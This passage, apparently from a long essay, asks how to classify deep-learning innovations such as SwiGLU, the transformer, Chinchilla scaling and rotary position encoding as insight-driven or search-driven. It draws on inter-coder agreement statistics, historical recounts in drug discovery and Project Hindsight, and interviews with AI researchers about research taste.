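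The parameter most worth keeping is v. In *Scientific Creativity*, Simonton sets each parameter to its extremes, which gives eight combinations. Two are forms of expertise and two are irrational. The other four, all those in which v is 0, are blind. A coder could therefore skip the formula and score v alone, while asking for the reasons behind it. Intermediate values have a natural meaning too, since Simonton calls an idea whose v lies between 0 and 1 a "hunch".

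### What to code, and into how many classes

Before applying any rule, coders have to decide what counts as one innovation. The gate could be a single item or three separate decisions: to try gates in attention at all, to put one on the attention output, and to give each head its own. The decision to try gates came from experience and a clue in earlier results, while the other two came from a grid of experiments. Coders would probably disagree about how to classify the gate as a single item. Splitting it into three makes classification fairly easy, but a heavily tuned innovation then contributes more items than a simple one, and most of the extra items will be search-driven. Finer units therefore tend to lower the share of items classified as insight-driven when each item counts equally.

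The rules should also classify episodes of discovery rather than the things discovered. Simonton gives the example of the Pelton water wheel, which two people invented independently. One adapted an earlier design, and the other had a lucky accident. Their wheels were identical, so nobody could tell from a wheel how its inventor had arrived at it.

Project Hindsight used the "Event" as its unit of study, defined as a new idea and the work that first tested it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering wanted independent investigators to describe the same advance in the same way, and wanted each Event to be short enough that the people involved could be identified. The Event would also be a sensible unit for deep learning, with one for each decision that changed what the team did next.

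Two classes are simple to count, but coders must then choose one even for cases that are divided between them. A "mixed" class avoids this, but coders may put every difficult case there. If they sort 50 innovations into 10 insight-driven, 15 search-driven and 25 mixed, the insight-driven fraction could be anything from 20% to 70%, depending on how the mixed cases are counted. A graded score from 0 to 4 holds more information, but only if each level has a written description, because one coder's 3 may be another's 2. A workable compromise is to record the facts first (whether there was a dated prediction, how many runs there were, and when the explanation appeared) and then assign a class from them by a fixed formula. Anyone who disagrees with the formula can change it without rereading the papers.

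Each innovation also needs at least two coders who don't see each other's answers, since otherwise the second will tend to follow the first. As far as possible, coders should not know how large the gain was or whether the innovation lasted, because an explanation looks more convincing once we know that the innovation worked. Complete blinding is impossible for famous innovations, which any competent coder will recognise. Using less knowledgeable coders would not solve this, because Hindsight's pilot studies found that results depended heavily on the investigator's experience. The project concluded that young scientists, however brilliant, generally lacked the background to recognise which advances mattered.

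### Measuring agreement between coders

The usual check on a coding rule is whether two people who apply it separately get the same answers. Raw agreement exaggerates this, because two coders who guessed at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

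A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders classify 50 innovations as follows.

| | Coder B: insight | Coder B: search |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: insight | 10 | 10 |
| Coder A: search | 5 | 25 |

The two coders agree on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. Coder A chose insight 40% of the time and coder B 30% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose insight in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of cases and both would choose search in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, so chance agreement is 54%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. By a common but arbitrary convention, values between 0.21 and 0.40 count as "fair", but that label is generous for a figure meant to support an argument about safety policy.

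Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly everything belongs to one class. If both coders called 42 of the 50 search-driven, agreed on only one insight-driven case and split on the other seven (four one way and three the other), raw agreement would rise to 86% while kappa would fall to about 0.15. Coders should therefore publish the whole table along with kappa. If they use graded scores or a mixed class, weighted kappa can treat a disagreement between insight and search as worse than one between insight and mixed.

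High agreement doesn't make a rule correct. Two coders who both trust each paper's introduction about where the idea came from could reach a kappa of 1 and still misclassify about half the cases. Low agreement is more informative because it shows that the rule or the record is too vague to support a numerical estimate.

### A recount in drug discovery

Drug researchers have had a very similar argument. In target-based discovery, researchers start from the hypothesis that acting on a particular protein will treat a disease, then look for a molecule that acts on it. In phenotypic screening, they test compounds on cells or animals and keep those that have a useful effect, whether or not anyone knows why. Two groups used this distinction to classify first-in-class drugs, which are the first to work in some new way, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

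In 2011 Swinney and Anthony examined the 259 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved from 1999 to 2008, of which 75 were first-in-class. Fifty of these were small molecules (ordinary chemical drugs) and 25 were biologics such as antibodies. Although the industry had concentrated on targets throughout the period, Swinney and Anthony credited 28 of the small molecules to phenotypic screening and only 17 to target-based work, a result that seemed to favor search.

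Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann disputed the 2011 count in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014). In an early version of their abstract, which covers approvals up to 2012, they attribute 73 of 106 drugs to target-based approaches and only 7 to true phenotypic screening. The final version adds another year, and the table compares it with the 2011 count.

| | Swinney and Anthony | Eder and colleagues |
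|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Small molecules, target-based | 17 | 45 |
| Small molecules, phenotypic screening | 28 | 7 |
| Small molecules, chemocentric | no such class | 25 |
| Biologics | 25, counted separately | 33 target-based, 1 phenotypic |
| Other | 5 | 2 |

Much of the reversal comes from different definitions of phenotypic screening. Swinney and Anthony used the term for all small molecules found by their effects without a target hypothesis. Eder and colleagues reserved it for tests of large numbers of compounds, mostly chosen at random, and put drugs developed from a known compound into a new "chemocentric" class. Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, is in this new class because it derives from a plant substance whose nicotine-like activity had been known since 1912. Of the 28 drugs that Swinney and Anthony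 credited to phenotypic screening, Eder and colleagues kept only two, sirolimus and daptomycin, under that label.

How biologics are classified matters just as much. Eder and colleagues counted them as target-based because their developers also start from a hypothesis about a target. Reclassifying the biologics in the 2011 figures this way raises the target-based total from 17 to 42, which puts it ahead of phenotypic screening, at 28.

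The two studies also differed on which drugs were first-in-class. Swinney and Anthony required a new molecular mechanism. Eder and colleagues required a new target or biological pathway, which excluded drugs that acted on an old target in a new way. For 1999 to 2008, Eder and colleagues list 67 first-in-class drugs, compared with Swinney and Anthony's 75. The Eder list omits five of the 28 drugs that Swinney and Anthony classed as "phenotypic", including the antipsychotic aripiprazole.

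The later count also covers five more years, which contributed 46 of its 113 drugs. Most of those 46 were target-based. Eder and colleagues found a median of 22 years between the first relevant publication and approval. The main tools of target-based research matured between about 1985 and 2000, so a count that stopped in 2008 would have missed many of their results. Swinney and Anthony had considered such a lag and saw no strong sign of it in their data. But relabelling can't account for everything in the later count. Target-based small molecules still lead by 45 to 32 if we leave out biologics and merge the phenotypic and chemocentric classes.

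Target-based discovery can still depend on search, so "target-based" shouldn't be read as "insight-driven". Of the 45 target-based small molecules, 21 came from screening, 18 from known compounds and only six from rational design. For the 21, researchers had a hypothesis about what the drug should act on, then tested large numbers of molecules to find one that did. The gate's history follows the same pattern. If a hypothesis about the target counts as insight, 45 of the 77 small molecules in the three named classes (58%) were insight-driven. If researchers must also have understood the molecule itself, only six (8%) were.

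### Project Hindsight and TRACES

An earlier dispute was about how much basic science contributes to new technology. The US Department of Defense set up Project Hindsight in the 1960s to find out what its research spending had achieved. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems and pieces of military equipment, looked for technology that earlier systems had not used, and traced it back to its origins, which the project called Events. They identified 710 Events and classified 91% as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two Events, came from undirected science, which is research done to expand knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

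The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected science, commissioned a reply. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers the histories of five innovations and sorts the key events into nonmission research, mission-oriented research, and development and application. About 70% of the events were nonmission research, the category closest to undirected science.

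| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 20 military systems, with comparable predecessors where possible | magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation |
| Earliest events | 1945 | 1850s |
| What investigators traced | knowledge that the predecessor did not use | the scientific and technological background of the innovation |
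| Share of undirected or nonmission research | 0.3% | about 70% |

TRACES covered a much longer period than Hindsight, and there is good evidence that the difference mattered. In TRACES, nonmission research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Its account of magnetic ferrites, a material for computer memory, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with the first commercial use in the early 1950s. Hindsight covered only about 20 years. By its own figures, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more, so Hindsight would have missed much of the undirected research.

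A longer window might not have closed the whole gap. Hindsight's Events become less frequent towards the start of its period, whereas one might expect them to become more frequent if a large body of relevant work dated from just before it. But early Events may also have been harder to find, because investigators relied on old files and participants' memories, both of which get worse with age. The teams had about three months for each system and, by the project's own estimate, found only a third to a half of the Events that a more exhaustive search could have found.

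Hindsight also excluded much science by comparing each new weapon with an older one. Knowledge used in both, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, could not count as an Event, however important it was. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering suggested that undirected research was useful largely through the education of engineers, and it warned readers against drawing conclusions about the value of the total stock of knowledge. TRACES had the opposite bias, because its five innovations were mostly new kinds of things, which are more likely to draw on recent basic science than the next model of a missile is.

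Both studies also gave every event the same weight. The creation of the transistor was one of Hindsight's few basic science Events, and it counted the same as a modest improvement to a component.

Unlike the two drug studies, Hindsight and TRACES have no cases in common, so no one can calculate how much of the disagreement each choice produced. Someone classifying deep learning innovations would face the same choices. A comparison of a current language model with the version before it would leave out gradient descent, attention and everything else the two share, while a history going back to the first neural networks would include them all.

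## How do well-known innovations come out under these rules?

SwiGLU, the transformer, the Chinchilla scaling law and rotary position encoding make good test cases because their inventors published fairly full accounts of them. Before classifying them, a coder has to choose the unit and the threshold for the trial-count rule. The unit here is the central design decision in each case, not the settings tuned around it. The threshold is ten designs, which is arbitrary, and anyone who prefers another can apply it to the same published counts.

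### SwiGLU

A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The original feed-forward layer multiplies a token's representation x by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero (a function called ReLU) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) added a gate. The new layer multiplies x by two learned matrices, V and W, and applies a function f to xW to get the gate. It then multiplies xV by the gate, number by number, and applies the final matrix.

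The idea came from the gated linear unit, or GLU, which Dauphin and co-workers introduced in 2016. Their f was the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Shazeer compared it with four alternatives: ReLU, two smoother functions called GELU and Swish, and no function at all. SwiGLU is the version with Swish. A gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer made the gated layers a third narrower to keep the number of parameters and the amount of computation the same. The table gives the logarithm of perplexity on held-out text after full training.

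| Function | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | not tested | 1.663 |
| None | not tested | 1.648 |
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |

Gating helped with all three functions that Shazeer tested with and without it, but which function to use was much less clear. GELU beat Swish by 0.003, which is within the noise Shazeer measured by repeating shorter runs. After further training on language-understanding tasks, the ReLU version had the best average on one set of tests and the Swish version on another. So the experiments supported gating but gave little reason to choose SwiGLU over its closest rivals. The developers of PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen still adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), and *Prox* (2026) describes it as still the most widely used gated variant.

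Shazeer declined to explain the result, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." Six years later Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, proposed an explanation. In a layer with a single input x and a ReLU gate, an active hidden unit contributes D(Gx + g)(Ux + u), where the other letters are learned numbers. Multiplied out, this has an x² term. An active unit in an ungated layer contributes only D(Gx + g), which is a straight line. The ungated network therefore approximates a curve with straight segments, while the gated one can use pieces of parabolas.

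Suppose the network divides the range of x into n equal pieces. Straight segments miss the curvature within each piece, so their error is proportional to 1/n². A parabola can match the curvature, which leaves an error proportional to 1/n³. Doubling the network's size should therefore cut the error to a quarter without gates and to an eighth with them. Queiruga trained small networks on a one-variable function and found that error fell as the number of parameters to the power −2.18 without gates and −3.12 with them, close to the predicted −2 and −3. On six problems with two to eight inputs, the gated networks improved faster on five and tied on the sixth, which was predicting Californian house prices.

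The theory also fits a detail of Shazeer's scores. A sigmoid levels off at 1, so a fully open sigmoid gate passes the signal through and adds no x² term, and the sigmoid version scored worst of the five gated ones. This is weak support because the explanation came after the scores were known. Queiruga then used the theory to design a new layer with three factors and a term in x³. Its measured exponent was about −3.5, which was better than the gated layer's but short of the predicted −4. Queiruga also warns that these are shallow networks on mostly smooth problems, and that the effect may not dominate in large models.

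Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude instead, in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, that gates help mainly by making training faster. In the two-layer network they study, the speed at which training reduces error depends on a condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix that describes how learning from one example affects the others. When the ratio is high, some errors shrink far more slowly than others. For n examples with d inputs each, they find that gating lowers the ratio from the order of n/d to the order of n/d². In their experiments, gated and ungated networks with the same training error did about equally well on new data.

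Both explanations could be right, because Queiruga's is about how well the best possible settings would fit, and Lyu and colleagues' is about how fast training approaches those settings. Shazeer's scores are inconclusive. SwiGLU's lead over the plain ReLU layer shrank from 0.053 to 0.041 when training lasted eight times longer, as we would expect if part of the advantage were speed, but most of the lead remained.

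SwiGLU is search-driven under most of the rules. Shazeer combined a known layer with known functions, and anyone could have tested the same combinations without a theory. Developers adopted SwiGLU years before either explanation appeared, so it fails the explanation rule even if both explanations are correct. It counts as insight-driven only under the trial-count rule with a threshold of ten, because Shazeer reports just eight designs, including the three without gates.

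### The transformer

Before 2017, most leading translation systems added attention to recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which process a sentence one token at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and kept the attention. Other groups were already using convolutions to reduce step-by-step computation, and self-attention, in which the tokens of a text attend to one another, had already worked in reading comprehension and summarization.

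"Attention Is All You Need" gives three reasons for using self-attention: the computation per layer, the number of steps that must happen in sequence, and the length of the path a signal travels between distant tokens. The table shows how each grows with n, the number of tokens in the text; d, the number of values in each token's representation; and k, the width of a convolution's filter.

| Layer | Computation | Sequential steps | Longest path |
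|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n²d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | nd² | n | n |
| Convolutional | knd² | constant | log_k n |

"Attention Is All You Need" points out that self-attention needs less computation than recurrence when a sequence has fewer tokens than its token vectors have dimensions, which was usually true of single sentences. Self-attention also shortens the path between distant words, which should make it easier to learn how they relate. Averaging over many positions was expected to blur detail, so the model uses several attention heads to counteract this.

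These reasons explain the transformer's speed better than its efficiency. Running many steps in parallel shortens training but doesn't reduce the number of operations. Gundlach and colleagues measured an advantage over LSTMs in the amount of computation, which must come from layers that need fewer operations, shorter paths or something else. The 2017 experiments don't separate their effects.

One component, the scaling of attention scores, does have a small derivation behind it. Attention scores a query against a key by multiplying their numbers in pairs and adding up the products. If the numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum of 64 products has a standard deviation of 8. The team suspected that scores this large would leave almost no gradient to learn from, so it divided them by 8.

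The paper also reports 19 variations on a base model. The base model, with eight attention heads, scored 25.8 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. A single head gave 24.9, 16 heads gave 25.8 and 32 gave 25.4. Learned position encodings scored 25.7, about the same as fixed ones. None of the variants put recurrence back, so they are only evidence about tuning. Evidence about the main idea has to come from comparing the transformer with other teams' systems. On English to German, the large version scored 28.4, against 26.36 for the best earlier result in the paper's comparison, and used less than a third of the computation.

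"Attention Is All You Need" describes how the team reached the design in a footnote about who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention. Noam Shazeer proposed the scaled scores, the multiple heads and the fixed position encoding. Niki Parmar "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants". The idea apparently came first, followed by a great deal of search, most of which the paper doesn't report.

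Under the source rule, the transformer is insight-driven if we take the paper's three reasons at face value. But the footnote gives no reason for Uszkoreit's proposal, and the team could have worked out the comparison of layers afterwards. Under the trial-count rule, the transformer is search-driven, whether we count the 20 published designs or the "countless" ones. The delay rule probably favours insight. Deleting the recurrent part of an existing model would also have removed its information about word order, so a blind attempt would most likely have failed. The team understood that it had to supply the order in another way.

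### Chinchilla scaling

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues concluded that developers should train very large models on a fairly modest amount of data and stop well before the loss (the average prediction error) levels off. For ten times more computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times more tokens. GPT-3, Jurassic, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, but their developers trained all four on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

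Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the recipe by training over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split between size and data in three ways:

- They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of computation.
- They fixed nine budgets of computation and varied the model size within each.
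- They fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the final losses. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The other two terms are the penalties for a model that is too small and for too little data.

The best model size grows as computation raised to a power, which the three methods estimate at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With an exponent of 0.5, ten times as much computation is best used to train a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

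They then tested the result on a model far larger than any of the 400. For the amount of computation used to train Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, the curves pointed to a model about four times smaller, trained on about four times as much data. The team trained such a model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. This was a demanding extrapolation, because Chinchilla's computation budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets in the second method.

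Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier mistake to how Kaplan's team set the learning rate. Kaplan's team had planned it for runs of about 130 billion tokens and had taken measurements partway through, when it was still high. The models therefore looked worse than they would have after a short run with its own schedule, which would have made small amounts of data seem less useful than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that many of the earlier models were very small.

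*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested the explanation with over 900 training runs. The researchers reproduced the Kaplan method and then corrected it one step at a time. Kaplan's team had obtained an exponent of 0.88, which it adjusted to 0.73. The table shows the values of a that Porian and colleagues found on one of their two datasets.

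| Method | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Kaplan method reproduced | 0.835 |
| Computation in the last layer included | 0.706 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 |
| Batch size and other settings tuned to model size, with no decay | 0.497 |

Leaving out the last layer had understated the computation by about 10% for the larger models but about 90% for the smallest. Warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises, had lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, as long as some small models should have trained in total. The batches of data were also so large that the best small models made only a few hundred updates. Hoffmann and colleagues had thought it essential to match the learning-rate decay to each run, but doing so barely changed the exponent, and the result in the last row agrees with their law without any decay.

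*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also attributes the discrepancy to Kaplan's incomplete count and small models. So the Chinchilla law has held up, although its inventors' main explanation of why Kaplan's law was wrong has not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a similar explanation, that Kaplan's team relied too much on the early part of training. The survey also stresses that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for lowering the loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train on far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

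Chinchilla fits neither class well. Under the trial-count rule it is clearly search-driven, because the team trained over 400 models. But Chinchilla was not one of those models, so the team didn't find it by selection. They used the runs to measure a curve, then used the curve to choose a design that nobody had tried.

Chinchilla is also the only one of the four cases that passes the prediction rule, because the team needed a forecast to choose the model's size. But the forecast came with little explanation. In the fitted formula, a equals β/(α + β), so model size and data should grow equally if the two penalties shrink at about the same rate. The formula doesn't explain why they do. A stricter rule that required a reason for the prediction would probably exclude Chinchilla.

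Three of the other rules depend on whether a measured regularity counts as understanding. If it does, Chinchilla's design came from analysis, a correct explanation existed when developers adopted it, and people without the scaling law would have had to test different splits of compute between model size and data at full scale, using as much compute as Gopher for each test. If it doesn't, Chinchilla is the product of a large grid of experiments that any well-funded laboratory could have run.

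### Rotary position encoding

Self-attention by itself ignores the order of tokens. The 2017 transformer added a pattern of sine waves to each token's representation to mark its absolute position. Later schemes encoded the distance between two tokens, which often works better. But these schemes altered the attention scores directly, which ruled out some faster forms of attention that never compute all the scores.

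Su (2021), in *Transformer Upgrade Path*, started from a requirement that would combine the two. The encoding f should modify each query and key using only its own position, yet the score between them should depend only on the distance. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, this means

⟨f(q, m), f(k, n)⟩ = g(q, k, m − n)

where the angle brackets stand for the operation that computes the score. Su solved the equation for vectors of two numbers by treating each as a single complex number, with a length and an angle. Setting m equal to n shows that the encoding can leave the length alone. Comparing neighbouring positions shows that the angle has to change by the same amount, θ, at every step. The solution is f(q, m) = q·e^(imθ), which rotates the vector by mθ. A query at position 7 turns by 7θ and a key at position 5 by 5θ, so the angle between them changes by 2θ, exactly as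 it would at positions 107 and 105.

Real queries and keys contain many pairs of numbers, and each pair rotates at its own speed. The requirement doesn't determine these speeds. Su copied them from the 2017 encoding and remarked that many other choices would have worked. He then let a network learn the speeds, found that they hardly changed, and went back to fixed ones. *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) treats fixed, human-designed encodings like this one as a limit on the bitter lesson.

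The first results were modest. On a Chinese legal task, Su's model scored 68.29% with texts of up to 512 tokens, compared with 68.10% for a similar model with the older encoding. With texts of up to 1,024 tokens, Su's model scored 69.79%. Stronger evidence came the following month from EleutherAI, a group of open-source researchers who had read Su's posts and were curious how well an encoding derived from first principles would do. They compared the perplexity of models using Su's encoding and two alternatives at two model sizes, with a different dataset for each size.

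| Encoding | About 125 million parameters | About 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute positions | 16.59 | 9.393 |
| Relative positions, as in the T5 model | 16.46 | 9.234 |
| Rotary | 15.78 | 8.784 |

Rotary encoding performed best at both sizes, and *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) confirms that long-context models still use it widely. But the table gives some evidence against the idea that it performed best because it encodes relative positions. The T5 method also encodes them, and it achieved only 16% of the total improvement in the smaller model and 26% in the larger one. The two methods differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relative positions. Still, Su's requirement seems to better explain how rotary encoding works than why it outperformed the other methods.

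*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021), the formal paper on the method, lists as another benefit that the link between two tokens weakens as they get further apart. Su's argument shows that an upper bound on the score tends to fall with distance, but the score itself can rise or fall below that bound. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined a trained model, Gemma 7B, in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), and concluded that this decay is unlikely to be the main reason the encoding helps. Gemma used the fastest rotations to attend to particular positions but relied most on the slowest ones, which the researchers suspect carry meaning. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) reports that rotating as little as 10% of the dimensions can work as well as rotating them all.

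Rotary encoding is the source rule's clearest case of insight, because Su published the derivation step by step. The derivation uses only the formula for attention and no measurements from inside a trained network, although Potts credits better position encodings partly to the study of learned representations. Under the trial-count rule, rotary encoding is insight-driven because Su reports just two versions, one with fixed speeds and one with learned speeds. The delay rule also suggests insight, though less firmly. Someone without the derivation might have tried multiplying by sine waves instead of adding them, but would have had no particular reason to arrange them as rotations. Residual connections and LSTM gating are other commonly cited cases of insight.

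### Where the rules agree and conflict

In the table, "depends" means that reasonable readings of the rule lead to different classes, and "no record" means that nobody appears to have written down a specific forecast before the first test.

| Rule | SwiGLU | Transformer | Chinchilla | Rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | search | insight | depends | insight |
| Prediction | no record | no record | insight | no record |
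| Trial count | insight (8 designs) | search (20 published) | search (over 400) | insight (2 designs) |
| Explanation | search | depends | depends | depends |
| Survival | search | depends | search | depends |
| Delay | search | insight | depends | insight |

The source and delay rules agree in all four cases, but this offers limited reassurance because both codings rely largely on the same evidence. There is no direct evidence about delay in any of the cases, so a coder has to imagine how people without the idea would have proceeded, based mainly on the story of where the idea came from. If that story is wrong, both codings are probably wrong.

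Trial count and source give conflicting classifications for both SwiGLU and the transformer, and no threshold for trial count would make them agree on both. Shazeer reported fewer designs than the transformer team did, so any threshold lenient enough to make the transformer insight-driven does the same for SwiGLU. The counts mostly reflect how much tuning a change needed. A new architecture has many settings to adjust, however good the reasoning behind it, while a one-line change to a layer can succeed after a few runs even when nobody had much reason to expect it to work.

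The explanation and survival rules give few firm answers because an explanation can be correct without accounting for the whole gain. The transformer's inventors were right about parallel computation, which explains its speed but not its efficiency. Su, who proposed rotary position embeddings, was right that rotation encodes relative position, but the claim about decay has held up poorly. A coder who accepts a partly correct explanation will classify both innovations as insight-driven under both rules, while one who requires an explanation of the measured improvement will classify neither as insight-driven.

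Chinchilla is insight-driven under the prediction rule, because its inventors forecast the right model size, but search-driven under the survival rule, because they were mostly wrong about why the earlier recipe had failed. Overall, it is insight-driven under four of the six rules if a measured regularity counts as understanding, and under only one if it doesn't.

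## What do researchers say about where their ideas come from, and how reliable is it?

The source rule relies heavily on inventors' own accounts of their work. Su published a derivation of rotary encoding, Shazeer joked about SwiGLU instead of explaining it, and most accounts fall somewhere in between. Interviews could fill the gaps. Three groups have interviewed AI researchers about how they work, but mainly to learn what would happen if AI took over the job, and none asked for an insight share. The interviews still contain evidence about research taste, which is a researcher's judgement about what to try and what to conclude from the results.

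### Planning takes little time

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and engineers for about an hour each. Owen found them through recent publications, existing contacts and referrals. Four had helped develop large language models, and the others worked on architectures and algorithms, on improving models after their initial training, or on interpretability. Owen asked them to describe a typical day and their main tasks, and then to predict which tasks AI could automate within five years.

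Six of the eight researchers stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are extremely important, though their descriptions suggest that these take little dedicated time. One said that the first decisions matter most because there is nothing to build on yet, so a researcher has to think from first principles. All eight said that engineering and debugging matter too and can take a lot of time. One estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails. Owen could not say exactly how long planning takes, because it overlaps with reading other people's work and designing experiments.

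The time researchers spend on a task does not measure how much it contributes to the result. The algebra for the Qwen gate fits in a few lines, yet it could have made three of five training runs unnecessary. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) make the same point in *Takeoff Forecast* with a hypothetical case in which implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and nobody can speed it up. Progress could still more than double if researchers chose much better experiments, because they would learn more from each one.

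Statements about importance don't divide the credit either, because planning and engineering can both be vital to the same project.

Engineering is not the same as search either. A researcher who spends a week fixing a program to test one idea has tried only one candidate. Another of Owen's participants spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the others, and this is much closer to the Qwen team's grid. A third described noticing something odd in a large model and reducing it to the simplest example that still showed it, which sounds more like a way of gaining insight. Owen's scheme would put all of this under designing experiments, so even an exact record of time spent under these headings would not separate insight from search.

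### Ideas are easier to produce than to judge

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) ran the largest of the three studies, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, including seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. They recruited through publications, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Their questions covered how AI might speed up AI research, what the risks would be and what governments should do, so interviewees mentioned human ideas only in passing.

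Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be the harder part for AI. Many thought AI lacked creativity. Two thought the problem was validation instead, because AI can easily produce many ideas but can't easily tell which are good. A PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. The student thought there is often no way to know in advance that an idea will change the field.

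If that is right, selection deserves much of the credit for the best innovations. But a researcher who can reject half of the bad ideas without testing them is also selecting, and is using some kind of understanding to do it. It is unclear from the interviews how often this happens. One professor in the study described automated AI research as an enormous search through all the decisions that affect a model, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work this way. The professor and the student seem to disagree about how much of research is choosing among known options.

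The figure of 15 is approximate. Field sorted the remarks into themes without a second coder, so there is no measure of agreement. About 86% of the people invited did not take part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in automating research.

### What better choices are worth

The remaining study, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), comes closer to quantifying the choice of experiments. In March 2024, interviewers spoke to five current or former employees of leading AI companies, whom they knew through professional networks. They asked each to imagine a company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast, while the computation available for experiments grew only at its usual rate. Most said the main bottleneck would be the time experiments take to run.

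The interviewers then asked how much particular improvements would help. The table gives the answers as multiples of current speed. The last column covers a whole project, and the others cover only its experimental part.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
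| 2 | 1.5 to 2 | less than fixing bugs | more than fixing bugs | about the same as fixing bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "massively speeds things up" | little effect |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 |

Two researchers thought that better designed experiments would speed up research by 10% to 15%, while two others thought they would at least double its speed. One argued that many people are already very good at choosing experiments and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could become. Another suggested that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so researchers with better judgement would find more of them.

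Insight may contribute a lot even if the estimate is low, because the question was about improvements on current practice. Researchers may already understand enough to choose almost the best experiments, which would leave little to improve. A low estimate could also mean that the choice hardly matters, because researchers will end up running most of the alternatives anyway.

The researchers' answers were also inconsistent. The low ends of Researcher 3's four estimates multiply to 400, but they expected overall progress to be only 20 times faster. Researcher 5's estimates multiply to 1.5 at most, but they expected three years of progress to take one. Some inconsistency is reasonable, because the improvements overlap and the list is incomplete. Still, Kokotajlo and Lifland found that across the group, the separate estimates combined to an average speed-up of about 14, compared with about 5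 when the researchers estimated the total directly. They attributed this gap to the great uncertainty and the short time the researchers had to think.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also ran their own survey, which gives the most direct estimate of how much research taste matters. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best person and one where everyone was as good as its median person. The median of the eight answers was that research would go 6.25 times faster in the first version. When the question covered only research taste, not engineering, the median was 3.25 times faster.

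On a logarithmic scale, 3.25 is about 64% of the way from no difference to 6.25. This figure doesn't measure insight's share. It compares the best researchers with typical ones at the same companies, so it leaves out everything that both groups understand, much as Project Hindsight left out Newton's laws. Taste also includes hunches, habits and a memory of what worked before. A researcher can have excellent taste in learning rates without being able to explain any of their choices. The sample is also very small, and the eight people in it are friends of the two forecasters and probably share many of their views.

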